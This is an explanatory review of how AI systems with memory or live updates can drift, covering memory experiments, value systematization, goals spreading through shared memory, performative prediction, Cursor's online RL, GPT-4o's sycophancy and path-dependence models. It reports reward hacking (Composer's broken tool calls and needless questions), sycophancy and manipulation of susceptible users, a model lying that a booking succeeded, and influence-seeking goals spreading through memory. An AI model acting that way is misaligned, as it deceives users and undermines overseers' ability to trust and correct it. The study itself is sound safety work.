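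Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these rates show how readily a model follows a bad pattern already in memory, not how often ordinary work would produce one. A further test partly addressed this limitation by letting the history develop over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent with ten requests. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund sometime after round 50 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

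This is one simulated scenario with ten test requests, so the exact round means little. But it does show that behaviour can change suddenly even when the store grows gradually. Defining drift as gradual change would exclude this case, which would be odd, since nobody decided on this change either. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually when models trained on data they had generated themselves.

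### Drift inside a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports far larger effects in simulated teams of agents over as many as 1,847 interactions. Detectable drift set in after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% for stable teams but 50.6% for those that had drifted. These figures are weak evidence about real agents because they all come from a simulation whose parameters also determined which answers counted as correct, so they show what would follow from the model's assumptions. The paper's very small p-values don't make the evidence stronger, because running more simulated cases can make p-values smaller.

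The paper offers a plausible mechanism. An agent's next input includes its past outputs, so one needlessly long answer can lead to more of them. An experiment on real agents could test this.

In Rath's model, agents with an explicit long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability score than agents that relied on an ever-longer conversation history. This seems to contradict the other studies, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues compare memory with no memory. A well-organised store could be safer than a cluttered conversation and still riskier than starting afresh. Rath's comparison may be more relevant for many products, because users who want an assistant to remember them can't start afresh.

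### From stored lessons to changed goals

None of these experiments shows that an agent's goals changed. The assistant that promises £20,000 has misused a record, and the agent that offers refunds may still be trying to serve its customers well. If someone deleted its memory, it would presumably go back to behaving as it did before. Changed behaviour is harder to distinguish from changed goals when the agent's memory contains conclusions about what it should be trying to achieve.

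An agent could pick up bad habits from the jobs people give it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to how work changes people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone in sales may get better at manipulating others. A developer can choose training tasks that don't reward such habits, but after release the agent learns from whatever tasks its users give it, and nobody has chosen those with its values in mind.

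The post also discusses value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main example is utilitarianism, where someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions about promises, fairness and kindness, decides that welfare is what they have in common, and from then on cares mainly about maximising it. The new principle is clear in cases where the old intuitions were vague, but following it can also lead to actions that the person would once have considered wrong.

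A hypothetical example shows how this could happen on a small scale. Over several months, an assistant's owner asks it to decline meetings that clash with her daughter's football matches, hold back work emails in the evening, and find her a shorter commute. The assistant records in its memory that "she wants to work less", which fits every request so far and is easy to apply to new ones. When her company invites her to lead a demanding project she has wanted for years, the assistant turns it down. Like the summary of severance payments, the note is simpler than the cases it is based on and goes beyond what they support.

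A frozen model can draw a conclusion from its owner's requests, but it loses that conclusion when the session ends, and the next session starts again from what the owner actually says. An agent with a memory can start from the conclusion, apply it, and save further notes that assume it is true, so its reasoning in one conversation can affect all the later ones. The original requests may no longer be in the store when a later session relies on the conclusion.

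Agents may not reflect on their goals in this way, and the post acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its account of what triggers value systematization. A system can work out how to achieve something without asking whether it is worth achieving, and developers may try to build agents that don't question their instructions. The post replies that planning already involves dropping subgoals that turn out to be pointless, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It admits that this habit is less certain to extend to the agent's most basic goals.

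It suggests several things that might prompt this. An agent told to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases in which it can't be all three, and it may settle them by ranking one above the others. It may also face situations for which people have no clear preferences, and have to work out what they would want. Its picture of the world could change. For example, an agent that cares about the welfare of conscious beings might come to doubt that consciousness exists, and would then have to decide what it cares about. Developers may encourage reflection too. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse the document's core values after careful thought, and that it wants to know if Claude disagrees.

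Systematizing values isn't always harmful. According to the post, it has also led people to extend moral concern to animals. The concern raised in the post is that nobody can predict where the process will end, but this is based more on analogies with philosophers than on observations of AI agents.

### How a goal could spread

Copies of a model that share a memory, like the coding agents that share a file, could pass on goals as well as mistaken notes. Today a model mostly has to go through people to influence other copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites reports of chatbot personas that persuaded users to start the same persona in other chats and to post the text that defined it on the internet. Copies with a shared memory could influence each other without a person's help.

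The post summarises Alex Mallen's argument that influence-seeking values could be common among the goals that end up in a shared memory, even if they are rare among instances. An instance that wants lasting influence has a reason to pass its values on to later instances, because they can carry on its work, while an instance that only wants to finish today's task does not. Mallen adds that most influence-seeking values are dangerous.

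A hypothetical example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose one instance in a thousand wants lasting influence and writes its goal into the shared memory every session, while the others write down a goal only once in 10,000 sessions. Over a million sessions, the rare instances add 1,000 entries and all the others together add about 100. About 90% of the goals in the memory would then come from 0.1% of the instances.

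These entries also stay in the store for every later instance to read until someone removes them, whereas a weakly inherited trait fades from one model to the next. The argument still depends on later instances adopting the goals they find, and a well-trained model might ignore or report them. In October 2026, Das, Tay and colleagues found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that goals can pass through memory to later agents, although the researchers had induced the original misalignment themselves.

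The routes to a changed goal could also combine. In the post's example, an agent acquires a bad habit limited to one kind of job, turns it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then passes the goal on through shared memory. The whole sequence is less likely than any single step, because every step has to happen.

### Readable memory, limited updates and character training

The post's first proposed response to these risks is readable memory, which a monitor can scan for worrying changes in the agent's goals. Scanning would probably work well against an entry that openly states a new goal, but it would be less effective against the severance summary, which looks harmless until Employee C asks a question.

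For cases like that, it makes more sense to check the question and the retrieved entries together before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this by looking for signs such as a mismatch between the person asking and the person in the record. When it raises an alarm, the system can drop the suspect entries, answer without memory or ask for verification. The monitor caught 97% of the memory-induced violations on the medical stream and 98% on the registrar's, but its accuracy scores imply that around half of its alarms were false. Its task was to predict the verdicts of the same overcautious judge, so its usefulness in practice is hard to estimate.

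Developers can also limit how far an agent can change from the version they tested. Short-term memory is a crude limit of this kind. It kept violations roughly flat, but it also makes the assistant forget what it promised last month. A limit on size won't always limit behaviour, though, since a single line about refunds and ratings can affect every later conversation. According to the post, limited, readable updates may be enough for most office work, but the hardest research may require unlimited changes to the weights. If agents with unlimited updates prove much more capable, and open-source developers release them, other companies will feel pressure to follow.

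The remaining option is to give the model a character that stays stable whatever it later reads or learns. The post expresses cautious optimism that training methods will improve enough to do this. For agents whose weights change in use, it suggests a little character training every day before the agent resumes work. The memory experiments offer some evidence that the model itself matters. Opus leaked fewer additional passwords than Haiku as its memory grew, and GPT-5 was the least susceptible of the models that Shao and colleagues gave misleading histories.

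They also tried a much simpler measure, telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. The coding agent's refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases with misleading histories, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The experiments did not test the daily character training that the post proposes. Even if that training worked, the misleading entries would still be in the store for the agent to read the next day.

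## Learning from the users a system influences

Real users react to what a system tells them, unlike the recorded emails in the memory experiments. A system that learns from these reactions learns partly from its own influence, which creates a feedback loop.

Suppose a recipe app suggests pasta a little more often than its users would choose it. Some of them cook pasta because it was the first thing on the screen. The app records the meal as evidence of what they like, and the developer trains the next version on those records. The new version suggests pasta even more often, and its predictions look more accurate because people who see more pasta cook more of it. The developer can't tell from the records alone whether users already had this taste or the app created it. Across millions of users, the same process could narrow what a whole population eats or thinks.

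A lineage of frozen models can have such a loop too, if each model trains on the behaviour of its predecessor's users.

### Forecasts that move their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of loop mathematically. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default. It charges applicants it considers risky a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

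Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Here the data depend on the model. Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using that model, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for the loss, a measure of the model's error on a data point *z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

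Retraining doesn't minimise this directly. It finds the next model, *θ*ₜ₊₁, by minimising the average loss on data from *D*(*θ*ₜ), which the previous model influenced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it influences produces the same model.

A bank that forecasts a single number shows how this works. Suppose 1% of its borrowers would default if it forecast no defaults at all, and each percentage point in the forecast adds *e* points to the true rate through higher interest charges. The true rate is then 1 + *eθ*, where *θ* is the forecast. When the bank retrains, its best new forecast is the rate it has just observed, so

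*θ*ₜ₊₁ = 1 + *eθ*ₜ.

With *e* = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and each round halves the remaining gap to 2. With *e* = 1.2, the next forecasts are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. A real default rate can't pass 100%, so the bank would run out of borrowers or someone would intervene.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *ε* measure how far the data move when the model changes, *β* how sharply the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data or the model, and *γ* how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*. For the bank, with squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the threshold is 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam and crowd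 onto it whenever the app predicts it will be clear, the app could switch between the two predictions forever.

The loss of a large language model doesn't have the simple curved shape that the proof requires. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of later work, reports that researchers have extended the convergence results to some neural networks, and that others have slowed retraining to prevent large jumps. Slower retraining wouldn't stabilize the bank's forecasts when *e* is 1.2. If the bank moved its forecast only a tenth of the way to the observed rate each time, each rise would still be larger than the one before, by 2% instead of 20%, though people would have longer to notice.

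### Stable and still bad

When *e* is 0.5, the bank ends up forecasting a default rate of 2%, and 2% of its borrowers default. Because the forecast matches the outcome, further retraining will not change it. Half of those defaults happen only because the bank predicted them, but checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this.

A stable model can also have the highest possible loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with an example. The model has one parameter, *θ*, between −1 and 1. It causes the data point *z* = 0.75*θ*, and its loss is ½*θ*² − *θz*, where lower is better. A model with *θ* = 1 produces *z* = 0.75 and has a loss of −0.25. On that data, the best choice is *θ* = 0.75, which would have a loss of −0.28. But once the developer deploys it, *z* moves to 0.56 and the loss is −0.14, worse than before. Further rounds repeat the pattern until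 the model settles at *θ* = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest it can be. At each step, a test on the existing data would have shown an improvement.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the best ones if a model's influence on the data is weak enough, but Miller and colleagues argue that this guarantee is too loose to be useful in many settings. They suggest that developers predict how people will respond to a new model before choosing it, rather than just retraining until the model stops changing.

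Even the model with the lowest performative risk may not be good for people. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast influences a biased coin. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that rate by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, at which the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This overconfident forecast has a lower error because it pushes the coin further towards heads, which makes the outcome less random. If a system forecasts people's choices, minimising this kind of error can reward it for making people more predictable.

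### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, deliberately runs a feedback loop. The loop began with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the reward with simplified numbers. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

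The training method needs users' reactions to the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before the next training step. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits code as an agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can produce a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if no result is significantly worse. The company measured the gains for Composer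 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users at the same time. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

Composer also found two ways to cheat. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have kept dropping. Cursor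 noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that learning from live use gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want working code and react when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat becomes something like a bug report. That is a fair point about programming, where bad work tends to show. But users' reactions didn't correct the habit of asking needless questions, because the reward Cursor computed from their behaviour had taught the model that habit, and someone had to monitor the editing rate to catch it.

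Changes in users' behavior could also affect the measure of success. A programmer who comes to trust Composer may read its edits less carefully, and an edit that nobody reads is likely to stay in the code. The persistence figure would then rise even if the edits were no better. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this happened, but the figure alone couldn't rule it out.

### The GPT-4o update

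In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

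Adding a new training signal can weaken the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the primary signal alone, training favours frankness. If ratings make up half of the total, the frank answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours flattery. The switch happens when ratings reach about 43% of the total. Several adjustments could each be too small to cross a threshold like this but cross it together, which would fit OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually.

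OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for different reasons. The safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. Results from its other automated tests were generally good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, as one would expect if training had made the model better at pleasing people. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, considered the decision to launch the biggest mistake of the episode. He was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings in this way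 before, after collecting them for a couple of years.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is good evidence for one part of the loop, in which users' approval changes a model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't want. It is much weaker evidence that the loop reinforces itself, because the new version was in full use for only a few days. People had little time to get used to flattery, reward it more often and so shape a later model.

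### Rewards that change with the person

Developers who train a model on people's ratings usually treat the raters' preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the system can change the preferences people use to judge it.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then rate each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps and +100 over three. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement have roughly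 this objective, because they count each click according to what the user wants at the time.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him that way and pull him back if he began to have doubts, which the paper calls reward lock-in. People's original preferences can also be wrong about what would make them happy. Derek, in another example, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

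Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows a system to act only if every version of the person who could result would be at least as content with the outcome as with having no system. In Bob's case, the system could meet this condition only by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

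The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not that training would lead a model to act on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated therapy patients to take drugs or commit violence if they seemed to want to. In another setting, it told users that a failed travel booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error message.

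In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated patients willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice. To see why such a small group is enough, suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one point with anybody else. Encouraging everyone changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. But if the model can tell users apart, it can encourage only the susceptible ones, which raises the average by 0.02. That gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it, so training can still reinforce this behaviour.

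Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the scores on those tests but made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Having another model discard problematic conversations before training generally worked better. In the booking setting, however, the model trained this way stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, which was less obvious.

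These results come from small, old models and simulated users designed to be exploitable. The users also followed the same rating rules in every round. The experiment therefore shows that training can lead a model to find users who are already susceptible, but it does not show whether a system would make more people susceptible over time.

### What a long record adds

Williams and colleagues' model had only a short description of each user, but an assistant that has served someone for years could draw on thousands of conversations. There is fairly good evidence that such records make models more agreeable, though the effect depends on the model and on what the memory keeps. There is less evidence that they make models more persuasive.

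Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without this history, and had another model judge whether the replies were overly agreeable. A memory profile drawn from the conversations raised this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

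Some of the increase may have nothing to do with knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that didn't come from the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate this effect from the effect of knowing the user, by giving models profiles that either match or don't match the simulated user. Jain and colleagues also tested whether political explanations leaned towards the user's views. The explanations leaned further only when the model could work out those views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

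How a system stores its history may matter more than how long that history is. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, and tested how often a model gave up a correct answer in favour of the user's wrong one. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

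Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that extracts short notes from a conversation. If a user makes a false claim and the assistant explains why it is wrong, the system may store the claim and drop the explanation. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0, the worst of the three systems, fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right, though, stored beliefs corrected most of the models' wrong answers to the moral dilemmas. Two simple changes, keeping the assistant's side of the conversation and summarising the history as a whole, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

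Studies of persuasion have mostly used far less information than an assistant's memory holds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that telling a model about the user made its political arguments at most one percentage point more persuasive, while filling them with facts and evidence worked much better. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. GPT-4 did better than human debaters when given demographic information about its opponent, but other large studies found that tailored messages added little to strong generic ones. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation, and most of the research tested one-off messages.

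Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, expects a lifelong memory to have a stronger effect than the demographic details, personality traits or hundred Reddit posts that earlier experiments used. This is plausible but an extrapolation, since more data about a person might add little once a model has the few facts that matter to the argument.

The closest test so far is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for relationship advice. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, one had the results of a survey about the user, and one had neither. Among the 992 people who completed five daily conversations, people felt closer to their chatbot over time and found it more competent and useful, but this was equally true of the chatbot without personal information. People were also no more likely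 to accept plainly impossible suggestions from the chatbots that had personal information.

Memory may have had two smaller effects. People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than those whose chatbot had no information about them, and the amount they disclosed about themselves grew a little faster over the week. If the second effect is real, it could create a separate feedback loop, in which memory encourages people to share more and the system then has more to store. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so either could be due to chance.

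Five days is also very short compared with years of use. Still, the main finding complicates the case against accumulated data, because repeated contact changed people's attitudes even when the system retained nothing from earlier interactions. A frozen model that stays in service could therefore have much of the same influence.

### Whether ordinary safeguards break the loop

Developers can limit how user feedback changes a model by running A/B tests, refusing to release versions that fail their checks, and rewarding long-term satisfaction instead of immediate approval. These safeguards have helped to some extent. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within days, and Cursor found and fixed both of Composer's tricks.

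An A/B test has a control group, which the recipe app lacked, so in principle it can reveal how a new version influences its users. But it must measure something other than the approval that training has already maximised. OpenAI's tests measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the sycophantic version did well on those measures. Each test also compares a version only with the one before it, so it could miss a slow build-up of flattery, like the gradual drift in Drexler's fleet of cars. Keeping a small group of users on an old version for a year would show more, though those users would miss a year of improvements.

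Checks before release are good at catching faults that somebody has thought to look for. After the April episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results looked good. Behaviour aimed at 2% of users is harder to catch, because an average over all users hides it. A five-hour cycle is also too short to measure an effect that takes a month to appear.

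Long-term satisfaction seems the most promising of these measures, and OpenAI turned to it first. In its initial statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Carroll and colleagues agree that this can help. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people lose trust in the recommendations, so a system that plans further ahead will avoid it.

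But a longer view also gives a system more time to change people and benefit from the change. Bob was safe from a system that planned only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with one lasting change of preferences. They prove that a system maximising a person's current ratings will always have an incentive to cause the change if it looks far enough ahead and the changed person gives higher ratings on average. They also describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to change her habits. She ends up eating badly but is truly content, so the outcome would count as a success in a survey of her long-term satisfaction.

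A more reliable check would use evidence that the system can't influence. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, since the model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer. In programming, running the code provides some of this evidence, because whether it crashes doesn't depend on how much the programmer trusts Composer. Personal advice can rarely be tested this way. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a marriage may judge the answer years later by values that the assistant helped to form.

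## Path dependence in systems that learn

A process is path dependent if its history affects where it ends up, so that two copies can remain different permanently even if they face the same later conditions. A feedback loop can run for years without being path dependent. The bank whose forecasts raised its own default rate settled at 2% after a first forecast of 0%. If it had started with a forecast of 10%, the next ones would have been 6%, 4% and 3%, eventually settling at the same 2%.

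*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A process is outcome-dependent if earlier events affect what happens in a later period. It is equilibrium-dependent if earlier events affect its long-run distribution of outcomes. The bank's forecasts are only outcome-dependent. Almost any assistant with a memory store is outcome-dependent too, because last week's notes affect this week's replies. Showing that notes from its first week still shape its behaviour five years later would take far more evidence.

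Drift, persistence and lock-in can all occur without path dependence. If a thousand copies of an assistant become less cautious and level off at the same point, they have all drifted, but their separate histories made no difference. The spam filter that nobody retrained for six years persisted without learning anything. Lock-in is about how hard a state is to leave, whereas path dependence is about how the process got there. Path dependence can also occur without lock-in. Two assistants could pick up different habits in their first week and keep them for years, even though their owners could erase either habit by deleting a file. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) explains that small early events determine which of several hard-to-leave states a process enters, but don't create those states.

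### An urn that copies its own past

The standard model of path dependence is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The recipe app would work like this if it picked each meal it suggested at random from the record of past meals and the user always cooked the suggested meal.

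Suppose the urn holds *N* balls and a share *s* of them are red. The next draw is red with probability *s*, so the expected share afterwards is

(*Ns* + *s*) / (*N* + 1) = *s*.

Nothing pulls the share of red balls back towards one half. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the expected final share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw changes the share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

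Before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The first *n* draws account for *n*/(*n* + 2) of the variance in that share. The first draw therefore accounts for a third of the variance and the first 18 draws account for 90%, even if millions more follow.

An early ball has this influence only because so many draws come after it. Drawing red, red, black leaves the urn with the same contents as drawing black, red, red, and each sequence has a probability of 1/12. Page reserves the term "path dependent" for processes in which the order of events can matter, so he doesn't apply it to the urn. David uses a wider definition, which requires only that a process's own history changes its long-run distribution. The wider definition is more useful for AI systems, since a developer whose assistants end up behaving differently from one another has a problem whether the order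 or the content of their experiences caused it.

### When history fades too slowly to help

Most systems also take in some material that they didn't influence. The recipe app's user might sometimes cook a dish that a friend recommended. To represent this, let a fraction *f* of the added balls come from an outside source with a fixed share of red, while the rest copy a drawn ball as before. Each addition multiplies the expected gap between the urn's share and the source's share by

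1 − *f*/(*N* + 1),

where *N* is the number of balls before the addition. Over many additions, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to *N* to the power −*f*.

The urn now eventually loses every trace of its early draws, but this can take a very long time. If half the new balls come from outside, the urn has to grow to four times its size to halve the gap. If a tenth do, it has to grow to about 1,000 times its size. In that case, an urn with 1,000 balls would have to grow to about a million to halve the gap and a billion to halve it again. Someone who cooks three meals a day for 50 years makes about 55,000 meals, so although the app's first suggestions stop mattering in theory, in practice they could affect what the user eats for life.

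Page makes a similar point about the ergodic theorem. If a process has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other, its long-run distribution doesn't depend on what happened early on. An AI system with finite memory and a fixed update rule might meet these conditions. But if there are enough states, the process can take so long to reach its long-run distribution that the theorem isn't useful for any period people care about.

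Early draws lose their influence slowly because the urn never discards a ball, so new balls have to outweigh a growing stock of old ones. Suppose instead that someone removes a ball at random whenever a new one goes in, so the urn always holds 1,000. If a tenth of the new balls come from outside, the gap halves after about 6,900 additions instead of a million. Deleting old records could therefore greatly reduce the influence of early accidents. If no balls come from outside, though, deletion eventually leaves the urn with only one colour, and copying can never bring the other back.

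The urn is only an illustration when applied to AI. Language models don't learn by drawing single balls, people don't cook everything an app suggests, and developers can change the update rule at any time.

### Increasing returns and the keyboard

Economists have used similar models to explain how one product can take over a market without being better than its rivals. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models people choosing one at a time between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Under increasing returns, each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

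Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. They value their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another adopter. The same can happen in B's favour, and on average one of the two wins after 441 choices. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that an economy can get stuck with an inferior technology in this way, and that standard taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

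Arthur's market ends with a single winner, whereas the Pólya urn can settle at any mix of colours. The urn copies past choices in proportion, but increasing returns exaggerate whichever choice is already ahead. An assistant's memory could have either effect, depending on how the assistant uses it. Imagine one that decides whether to ask before sending an email by looking up three random entries from last month and doing whatever it did in most of them. If it acted alone in a share *x* of those entries, the share next month will be

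3*x*² − 2*x*³,

which is the chance that at least two of the three show it acting alone. An assistant that starts at 45% falls to 43%, 39% and 34%, and is below 2% after seven months. One that starts at 55% rises above 98% in the same time. If the assistant looked up only one entry, its expected share would stay where it was.

A steady supply of outside examples also affects this assistant differently from the urn. In the urn, any steady supply, however small, eventually brings the mix to match its own, but the assistant's habit persists unless the supply is large enough. Suppose the owner adds examples in which the assistant asks first, so that they make up a tenth of each month's entries. An assistant that starts out acting alone 90% of the time levels off at 83%. If the owner's examples make up more than a ninth of the entries, the assistant eventually stops acting alone. Years of correction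 just below that share would leave the habit in place.

The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to an inventor's attempts to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs avoided the jamming problem, and some had a more sensible layout. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Typists had a reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and their training gave offices a reason to buy it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

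David identifies three conditions behind this result. The typewriter and the typist's training had to match, each layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and the investment in training was hard to reverse. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a typewriter's keys cheaply, but typists couldn't unlearn a layout as easily, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

### Whether the mistake was avoidable

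In David's account, US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that a faster layout, the Dvorak keyboard, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. If so, it seems odd that businesses didn't switch. David's explanation is that employers had little reason to pay for a skill that typists could take to another firm. Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who had already disputed the evidence about the keyboard, objected to the wider argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

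- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any alternative.
- Second-degree: the result turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when making the choice.
- Third-degree: the result is worse, and a feasible way to recognise and achieve a better one existed at the time or exists now.

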